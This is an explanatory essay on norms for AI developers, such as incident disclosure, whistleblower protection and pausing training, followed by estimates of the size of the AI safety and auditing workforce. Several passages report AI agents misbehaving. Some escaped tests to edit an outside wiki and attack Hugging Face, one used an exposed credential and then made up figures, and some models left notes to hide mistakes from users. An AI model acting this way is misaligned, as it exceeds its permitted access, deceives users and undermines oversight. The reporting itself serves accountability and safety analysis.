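Scientists once agreed to pause promising research because it might be dangerous. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, eleven researchers led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause.

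In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They also agreed that a few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous microbes, should not be done with the equipment then available.

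The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. An institution that broke them could lose its grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval, the NIH withdrew some of his funding. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

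Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. Congress considered several bills to cover industry and passed none. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques.

Conditions in 1974 favoured restraint. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and there were no products to sell. The pause lasted only about seven months. AI developers have many billions of dollars at stake, and nobody can assure them that a pause would end within months.

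### Six candidates for AI

People have proposed many conventions for AI. The six in this table come up often.

| Expected behaviour | Expected of whom | What violators face now |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents publicly | Developers | Bad publicity if someone else finds out |
| Let people warn outsiders of danger without reprisal | Developers and their managers | Lawsuits in some places |
| Refuse unsafe work, and don't take over work that a colleague has refused | Employees | Nothing formal |
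| Disclose the use of AI | Authors, advertisers and professionals | Embarrassment, or rejection by a publisher |
| Make AI systems identify themselves | Developers, and companies that use AI to deal with the public | Fines in some places |
| Slow development when safety work lags behind | Developers | Criticism |

Social penalties in AI research are weak compared with those in biology. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), the political philosopher recalled that biomedical researchers had agreed not to edit the genes of human embryos with CRISPR. When one scientist did it anyway, journals and conferences shut him out, and China later jailed him. Reich said that almost no one could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had shunned them for building a model. Shunning did not prevent the embryo experiment, but other biologists learned from it what to expect if they did the same.

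### Reporting incidents

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. They found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

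The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. The company had treated the posts as a research finding and said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting them. The Next Web countered that OpenAI had already signed the European code of practice. For example, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to officials, though not to the public.

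OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. In one, a model had been asked about a Californian county's revenue. It searched public code for a password-like key that someone had left exposed, failed to get the data, and made up the figures. In another, models in training left their later selves instructions to conceal mistakes from the user.

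Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the process works:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. The safety and alignment teams decide whether it is ready to disclose, needs a minor investigation or needs a larger one.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is ready within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer.
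4. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can take it to senior leadership.

OpenAI says a case can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a pattern. That makes the framework broader than most laws on serious incidents and lets other developers learn from near misses, as pilots do from the confidential reports that NASA collects. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it expects the slowest track to apply mainly to complex cases that involve outsiders. The wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face could both be such cases, so the people with the most at stake might wait longest. The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, eleven months before anyone outside OpenAI heard of it.

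A company that reports its failures also looks worse than a rival that does not. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared framework with explicit disclosure standards, and that he hopes this one will inform future standards and regulations. A common definition of an incident would help outsiders tell whether a company that reports unusually few incidents is safer than others or is leaving incidents out.

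### Warning outsiders and refusing unsafe work

Public reporting depends on employees willing to speak up when their managers would prefer silence. In 2024, journalists revealed that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for concerns and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

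Companies have since adopted part of this. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The company can still decide what counts as good faith, so employees who depend on their salary may want stronger protection.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks, and it does not cover reports to journalists. In Europe, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in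 August 2026. European law also covers people who go public because officials failed to act or because the danger is imminent.

Some employees resign so they can speak out, but refusing a task while staying in the job is harder. American safety law sometimes lets workers refuse a task that could kill or seriously injure them. It offers little protection to an engineer who refuses because a model might endanger other people.

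Refusal can work when enough skilled people join in. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees, less than 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The objectors were far below the threshold in Centola's experiment, but they were hard to replace, so the company could not ignore them. But other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025. The employees changed one company's decision for a few years but did not create a convention that its competitors followed.

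### Saying when AI is involved

Mathematicians are working out a convention for AI's part in their papers, but they disagree about who deserves credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author.

The dispute matters for safety mainly because an author also answers for a paper's mistakes. If only people can be authors, every paper has at least one person who can be asked to correct it. Mathematicians can enforce this rule through journals and appointments, without government help. Disclosure of AI use will be harder to enforce, because a reader cannot reliably tell whether a paper that mentions no AI was written without it.

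The expectation that machines identify themselves is older. In May 2018 Google demonstrated a system that telephoned a hair salon to book an appointment, and the receptionist apparently took its voice for a person's. After public criticism, Google promised that the system would identify itself. Since 2019 California has banned bots that hide what they are to sell something or win a vote. Since August 2026 the European Union has required developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

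These rules are about honesty towards customers, but identifying agents on the internet can also show who is responsible for an attack. For a week in July, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. It would have known at once if the agents had carried a label naming their operator. Developers cannot rely on agents that break out of a test to label themselves, so they would have to build the label into the network that carries the agents' traffic. Agents that escaped that network might still lose the label.

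### Slowing down

Slowing down is the most expensive of the six conventions. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

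Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks the direct effect will be tiny. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

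The group expects more from another Anthropic decision, which is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the wait continued throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These figures come from a model of events that have not happened, so they are better for comparing the two measures than for predicting dates.

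The delay could matter more as an example. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This resembles Bicchieri's account because each company learns what others do and what people it values think it should do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. He adds that Anthropic's racing leads other companies to race to superintelligence, and that a company could set this kind of example while in second place.

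Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. This convention therefore depends on protection for whistleblowers, or on embedded evaluators who can see what the computers are doing.

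Rivals have made only conditional promises. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. But Fortune (2025) reported that the company's 2025 safety framework allowed it to reconsider its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would then follow the convention only while others did, which is how Lewis and Bicchieri expect people to behave. Under such conditions, one careless release could lead developers across the industry to relax their safeguards.

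Many employees doubt that companies can solve this themselves. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 people at frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development.

### Safety culture

Staff inside the company also have to take a convention seriously. They may follow a rule about incidents only when an auditor is watching, or fill in its forms without thinking about the danger. David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argues that most safeguards turn into box-ticking without a culture of safety, and gives several reasons why AI companies struggle to build one.

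A safety culture requires staff to agree on what the risks are, and in AI they often don't. People also take more care when they might be hurt themselves, as pilots might be in a crash, but the worst harm from AI may come years later and to other people. Safety cultures usually grow out of routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known hazards, but many AI risks have not yet appeared. AI companies also took on habits from academic researchers, who share results openly and rarely have to think about dangers from their work, and from start-ups, which reward speed. Manheim adds that AI companies seldom hire people for their interest in safety culture, and that an established culture is hard to change.

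Some of this has become less true. Developers now have plenty of incidents they could base drills on, and OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for checking very serious alerts is the kind of routine Manheim thought AI lacked. His point about who gets hurt still applies, and the company's behaviour before July supports it. Organisations that handle danger well treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong. But OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May, nothing terrible followed, and the tests continued.

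Manheim would start by looking for future risks systematically, inviting people to attack the company's systems, and using audits to make poor safety widely known. Leaders also have to accept the disruption that false alarms cause. If a manager complains about a lost day, the next person who sees something odd will probably wait to report it.

### When does a convention need a law?

Critics of voluntary restraint expect it to fail once breaking it is profitable enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns conflict with his company's interests, and notes that they did not lead him to postpone its public share sale. Anthropic held the sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Karpf thinks the bank examiners Amodei cites are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

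The two-firm game supports much of this objection. If carelessness gains a firm *g* points instead of one, the firm will be careful only when *sq* > *g*. Since *q* cannot be more than 1, disapproval cannot make a firm careful if *g* is larger than *s*, however much the firms trust each other. Google's promise about weapons lasted while the business it gave up was small. A company that expected to lead the world in superintelligence might accept almost any amount of disapproval.

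But the objection doesn't show that conventions are useless. The biologists kept to their pause because colleagues and funders mattered more to them than a few months' lead. Anthropic has also made a real sacrifice, even if the effect on the whole field is small.

A legal penalty *p* changes the condition to *sq* + *p* > *g*. If *p* is larger than *g*, a firm will be careful even if it expects its rival to cheat. With *g* = 1 and *s* = 2, a smaller penalty of half a point means that a firm will be careful if it thinks the chance of a careful rival is more than a quarter, instead of more than a half. So a law that is too weak to work alone can still make a convention easier to start. The NIH guidelines had this advantage because most of the scientists they bound had already accepted the idea behind them.

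Conventions about credit and labels can probably work with little law, at least among people who care about their reputation with one another. The law needs to set a minimum for incident reporting, because those who stay silent benefit and outsiders often cannot detect the silence. Whistleblowers need legal protection because their employer gains from their silence and they bear the consequences of speaking.

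Slowing AI development is the convention that most needs the support of law, and one country's law may not be enough. Amodei wants a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors. Lifland estimates this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an agreement between the two governments.

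## How many people work on AI safety?

Auditing, embedded evaluation and incident reporting all need staff, but no official body counts the people who work on AI safety. Unofficial counts range from a few hundred to several thousand, mainly because they cover different employers and kinds of work.

In the most detailed count, from September 2025, one researcher estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, such as testing models and studying how they work inside, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the same researcher estimated a total of about 400, of whom 300 did technical work.

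For the 2025 figures, the researcher searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, and found about 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. The researcher then used each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many people there worked on safety.

People at some of these organisations disputed the guesses. The list counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but one member thought 18 was closer. It counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but an employee thought only about a quarter of the work there concerned the most advanced AI. The list also left out many Chinese groups, and academics who work on safety without calling it that. Most critics thought the total was too low. One noticed that the researcher kept revising the figures for earlier years upwards, and suggested that the true technical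 figure might be 50 to 100% higher, which would make it 900 to 1,200.

Government institutes made up a small part of the total. The researcher guessed there were 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and 10 at CAISI in the United States.

### Safety staff at four companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson looked only at leading AI companies and wrote that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as roughly 373 safety staff out of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It adds that about 200 of the safety staff reportedly worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and that Olson did not disclose how she defined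 a safety job.

The 2025 list had only 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, and did not include xAI. It had 25 people at OpenAI, an eighth of the later figure. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The later figure probably includes people who write rules for users or investigate abuse, whom the researcher seems to have left out.

A company can also change its total quickly by moving people between teams. In November, Anthropic moved 100 or more people to projects such as alignment. If they all count as safety staff, they would add more than a quarter to Olson's figure for the four companies.

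Safety teams can grow and still become a smaller share of a company. Shortly after Olson's column, news reports said that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during 2026. The research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Vacancies reflect only hiring plans, but these suggest that much of the growth will be in sales.

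### What counts as AI safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They think most researchers would accept this broad definition if asked. But in practice, many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on biased algorithms, surveillance, misinformation or privacy as marginal.

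Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to the narrower usage because the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and which experts governments consult. They want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely, and people to judge each project by how much harm it could prevent. These are good reasons to use the broad definition when setting policy. But finding out whether enough people are studying loss of control over AI still requires a narrow count, because a broad count that includes many privacy researchers could hide a shortage.

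Their definition covers only research, and many people check AI products without doing research. In 2024 the British government estimated that about 12,500 people in Britain worked in AI assurance, which means measuring whether AI systems meet requirements and telling others the result. They worked for 524 firms, 84 of which specialised in assurance. This workforce is eleven times the 2025 worldwide count of AI safety workers. Assurance includes routine checks for accuracy, bias and data protection, so most of these people probably never test a frontier model.

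The careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours gives an estimate between these figures. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, it thinks several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at the large developers and universities.

Counting the people who build AI is hard for similar reasons. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that measures of the AI workforce often combine jobs that need very different skills. Any ratio of safety staff to developers therefore depends on two uncertain definitions.

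### Could there be a million by 2040?

McGregor predicted millions of people by 2040. If the field had 1,100 people in 2025 and grows at the same rate *g* every year, the number in 2040 will be

*N* = 1,100 × (1 + *g*)<sup>15</sup>

| Annual growth | Time to double | People in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 3.6 years | about 19,000 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | about 170,000 |
| 57% | 1.5 years | about 1 million |
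| 65% | 1.4 years | about 2 million |

The researcher got the lowest growth rate by fitting a curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025. This rate is probably too low, because the researcher assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, counting 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind even in 2010. That makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow.

The 40% annual rate is based on growth from 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, and it is probably too high. The 2025 count included more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022, so part of the apparent growth comes from better searching. The true rate is probably between 21% and 40%, which would leave the field far short of a million people.

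The required growth rate also depends on the starting number. If 5,000 people worked on AI safety in 2025, a figure consistent with the 80,000 Hours estimate, the field would need to grow by only 42% a year to reach a million.

Some individual companies have grown faster than any rate in the table. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year. But that was over four years, from a small base and with a lot of investors' money. Growth usually slows as an occupation gets larger. ISC2, the main professional association for cybersecurity, estimated that the world's cybersecurity workforce grew by 0.1% in 2024.

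### How large are comparable workforces?

Cybersecurity is the closest comparison to AI safety, since it also protects software from failures and attackers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts accountants and auditors together, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes its planned staffing. McGregor's own comparison is environmental sustainability, and Britain's Office for National Statistics estimates how many people work in "green" industries such as renewable energy.

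| Workforce | Year | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations, worldwide | 2025 | 1,100 full-time equivalents |
| American nuclear regulator | 2025 | 2,900 full-time equivalents |
| AI assurance, Britain | 2024 | 12,500 |
| Green jobs, Britain | 2023 | 690,900 full-time equivalents |
| Accountants and auditors, United States | 2024 | 1.6 million |
| Cybersecurity, worldwide | 2024 | 5.5 million |

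The American nuclear regulator oversees fewer than 100 working power reactors, along with nuclear materials in medicine and industry, yet it planned for more than twice as many people as the 2025 count found in AI safety worldwide. Cybersecurity and accounting have larger workforces because every company that uses computers or handles money needs some of this work, so the number of jobs rises with the number of companies. Most cybersecurity staff protect their own employer's systems, and most accountants and auditors work on the books of ordinary businesses.

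A figure in the "millions" is plausible for AI safety only under a similarly broad definition that includes people who check and monitor AI wherever it is used. These might be bank employees who test lending software, hospital staff who review a model's diagnoses, and security teams who monitor a company's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such work to spread through ordinary jobs. If 40 million people each spent two hours of a 40-hour week on it, that would amount to 2 million full-time equivalents.

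Researchers who study catastrophic risks, and auditors of frontier developers, are much less likely to number in the millions. There are only a few frontier developers to audit.

### A shortage of auditors

Today's auditors may be unable to audit even a few AI developers. A column summarised in CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) objected that Illinois's new audit law describes a profession that does not exist.

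The bill before the Massachusetts legislature would go further, requiring a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety practices and an independent evaluation of its models for catastrophic risk about every four months, according to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026). Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of those skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions or the questions about how a company governs itself. Nat Purser of AVERI called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though she did not think it impossible.

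As a rough estimate, suppose the Massachusetts rule covered two models from each of six developers, and each evaluation took ten people two months. The 36 evaluations a year would take 720 person-months, or 60 people working full time, not counting the annual audits. So the immediate shortage is probably dozens or hundreds of experts.

METR, which now does much of this work, had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. The 2025 list gave it 31. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wants it to be many times larger, but said that it could raise the money and still not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. The six employees who moved into Anthropic's offices in October were about a sixth of its August staff.

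Counting organisations can make the supply of independent evaluators look larger than it is. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring across the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that promotes independent testing. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Many of the twelve also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Bak-Coleman is not a neutral observer, since he dismisses the fear, shared by many of these groups, that AI will destroy humanity. But the overlaps matter to anyone who wants a second opinion from people without ties to the first evaluator.

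Other industries could supply some auditors. Firms that assess cybersecurity, such as Schellman, already sell AI assurance. Their staff know how to examine a company's procedures and records, but testing whether a model hides its abilities takes different skills. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so those skills also go out of date.

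### Many beginners and few senior staff

Many people want to enter the field. About 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish a technical research fellowship in AI safety in 2026, roughly twice as many as the 2025 count found in the whole field. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some still leave places empty. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If every programme matched that rate, fellowships would add at least 1,600 people to the field in one year. The actual number is probably much lower, because MATS is unusually prestigious and some people complete more than one fellowship.

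Employers lack experienced researchers to supervise these beginners, so they look for people who can already work alone. Research managers and heads of operations are especially scarce, and an organisation without a head of operations struggles to hire anyone else. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to assess them.

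Much of this evidence comes from a newcomer to the field, who reviewed public posts and documents in April 2026. The review relied heavily on a few organisations and found little recent information about policy jobs. Barnes's difficulty hiring at METR supports the review's main conclusion about experienced staff.

A simple model shows how much a shortage of mentors can limit growth. Suppose each senior researcher trains *m* juniors at a time, each junior becomes senior after *T* years, and nobody leaves. The number of senior researchers is then multiplied by 1 + *m* every *T* years, so the annual growth rate is (1 + *m*)<sup>1/*T*</sup> − 1. With three juniors and three years of training, the field grows by 59% a year, just enough to pass a million by 2040. If training takes five years, growth falls to 32% a year and the field reaches about 70,000 by then. Growth would be faster if the field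 recruited experienced people from other industries, and slower if people left.

Information security is another gap. Nearly half of the vacancies at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, according to an analysis the April review cites, but very few programmes train people in security for AI.

Governments face further obstacles to hiring. Their jobs are often in one city, such as Washington or Brussels, and may require citizenship, a particular degree or a security clearance, which can take many months. Most American civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000, less than half of METR's top salary. These limits are a problem for a bill that Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing. It would have the government do some of the verification until there are enough private auditors, so the government would have to recruit from the same small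 group of experts.

Safety testing is short of time as well as people. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days with a new model before its release, instead of weeks. Several testers often share one connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in time. The tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

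## What could a much larger safety workforce do?

More people would help with most AI safety work, but some tasks would benefit much more than others. Hundreds of people can divide up the reading of alerts with almost no loss of efficiency. When a team is working out what caused an accident, adding people beyond the first few investigators speeds up the work only a little.

### Research

A researcher who finds a better way to make models safe can help every developer, because published methods are easy to copy, whereas an auditor's findings usually concern one company. The best new researchers may therefore contribute more than anyone else in the field, but most research projects have little effect, and it is hard to predict which ones will matter.

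Extra researchers also need experienced supervisors, who are scarce, and computing power, which is expensive. Some need access to a model's internal workings, which the leading developers rarely give to outsiders. The work is easy to split into separate projects, so ten teams can try ten ways of detecting deception. Adding people to a single project helps less, since ten people who share one experiment will mostly be waiting for the same result.

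### Testing models

Computers run most evaluations, so new testers mainly contribute ideas, such as a new way to attack a model or a reason to doubt that a test measures what it should. Specialists can work separately, with biologists testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons while security experts test whether it can hack.

Many people can also search the same model for flaws, though each one adds less than the last. Suppose each tester has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If *n* testers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 65% for 10 testers, 88% for 20 and 99.5% for 50.

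Real testers are less independent than this. Fifty people from the same training programmes may all look in the same places and miss something that one outsider would notice. This is a good reason to recruit from other fields, especially if Bak-Coleman is right about how much today's evaluation groups overlap. Adding testers also achieves little unless developers give them more access.

### Audits and accident investigations

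Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching each role on the development team. If no auditor understands how a company prepares its training data, for example, the team has to take that part of the work on trust. Adding one person with the missing expertise can therefore help a great deal, much more than adding a second.

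Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. He said that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. But if 100 auditors each spent ten hours a week interviewing the developer's employees one at a time, the interviews would take up 1,000 hours of staff time a week, equal to 25 employees working 40 hours each. Auditors can divide the work by department, but a few of them still have to combine the findings into one judgement.

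Accident investigations have the same bottleneck. After the Hugging Face attack, METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, so more human readers would have helped. Suppose one person would need 100 days for an investigation, 80 to read records and 20 to work out what happened, and only the reading can be shared. Ten people would finish in 28 days and a hundred in just under 21, so the extra 90 people would save about a week.

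Serious accidents also happen irregularly, so a large permanent team would need other work between them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents in American aviation, railways, roads, shipping and pipelines with about 400 staff. A similar body for AI could probably start smaller.

### Monitoring and standards

Once a model is in use, software can check its output and send suspicious cases to people for review. The number of reviewers needed depends mainly on how many cases the software flags. Suppose a company handles a billion conversations a day and its software flags one in 100,000, or 10,000 a day. If each reviewer checks 50 cases a day and works 220 days a year, the company needs about 330 reviewers. If the software flags one in 10,000, it needs about 3,300.

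Reviewing alerts is easy to divide among many people, but better software could remove most of these jobs. Extra reviewers also don't help unless someone acts on what they find. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and let the test continue. That was a failure of judgement and authority, and a second person on duty might have given the same advice.

Chiodo wants to monitor a model by sampling its behaviour when it does not detect that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling does not let people anticipate new problems. A company therefore needs people to invent tests as well as people to monitor models.

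Writing standards employs the fewest people, and adding members to a committee can slow it down, because the number of pairs who might disagree rises from 45 in a committee of ten to 780 in a committee of 40. Europe's committees relied on volunteers, so a few paid drafters would probably have helped more than many extra members. Laboratory staff would also help by checking whether two teams get the same result when they run the same test on the same model.

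### Safety work in ordinary organisations

Most organisations that use AI buy it from someone else, and the seller cannot foresee everything that can go wrong in a particular hospital or bank. A model that sorts patients by urgency may work well on the developer's data but badly on one hospital's patients. An AI agent at a law firm may have access to every client's files when it needs only one client's. Someone on site has to notice these problems, limit what the system can do, and take over when it fails.

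One more competent person can make a visible difference, especially in an organisation where nobody is doing safety work. The work also divides easily. Each employer has its own data, staff and software, so a thousand hospitals can check their systems at the same time.

Some industries already work this way, including most of cybersecurity. In 2011 American regulators told banks to have their financial models, including any bought from suppliers, challenged by people who understood the models but had not built them. The European AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee those systems.

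What a larger safety workforce could do depends mainly on whether employers listen to it. A bank that expects a new lending system to save money has reason to overrule an employee who finds fault with it. The staff may also lack the right skills. When IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed people who work on AI governance in 2025, about half were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, where they may have learned what the law requires but not how to test a model.

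A hospital's safety staff could do nothing if a developer lost control of a model in its own laboratory. But people at other companies can limit the damage, as Hugging Face did when it cut off OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were.

### How many people could frontier auditing employ?

The rough estimate of 60 evaluators for the Massachusetts bill left out its annual audits. A fuller calculation, again with illustrative team sizes and durations, goes as follows:

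1. Six developers each have three risk evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes 12 people eight weeks. That is 6 × 3 × 12 × 8 = 1,728 person-weeks.
2. Each developer also has one compliance audit a year, which takes ten people 12 weeks. That is 6 × 10 × 12 = 720 person-weeks.
3. The total is 2,448 person-weeks. If a person works 44 weeks a year, the job needs about 56 full-time equivalents.

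The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Assumptions | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Half as many people in each evaluation | 36 |
| Base case | 56 |
| Two models from each developer, evaluated separately | 95 |
| Twenty developers | 185 |
| Twenty developers, two models each, all teams twice as large | 633 |
| Fifty developers, two models each, all teams twice as large | 1,582 |

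A stricter regime might also keep 50 embedded evaluators at each of the 50 developers year-round, which would add 2,500 people and bring the total to about 4,100. It would also need managers and people to recheck the auditors' work, but they would not change the scale. Frontier auditing could use anywhere from tens of people to a few thousand. Employing a million at the base-case rate would require about 108,000 frontier developers.

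Only organisations that use AI could create millions of safety jobs. If safety work at these organisations needed a fifth as many people as cybersecurity does, it would employ about 1.1 million, though the fraction is a guess.

The distinction affects what training is needed. A government that wants competent audits of frontier developers needs to find perhaps a few hundred unusually skilled people, and a mass training programme would be a slow way to find them. Safe AI in hospitals requires short courses for people who already work there.

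### Will AI do the work itself?

These estimates assume that people do the work, but AI is already better than specialists at part of it. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 models could design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended problems like those that researchers at frontier developers work on. Each model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for all models, ran them. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours on an H100, an AI chip.

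The researchers also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, so it could reach an expert's score with less than half the computing. The size of this lead is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Each problem had three experts on average, so the best human attempt may fall well short of what the best people in the field could do.

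By this measure, the leading models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration.

TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test how well a model can choose one. On that skill, the evidence favours people. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had a confident preference. A human researcher would agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test is from August, and it measures agreement with experts rather than correctness. The experts could share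 a mistaken view of what matters.

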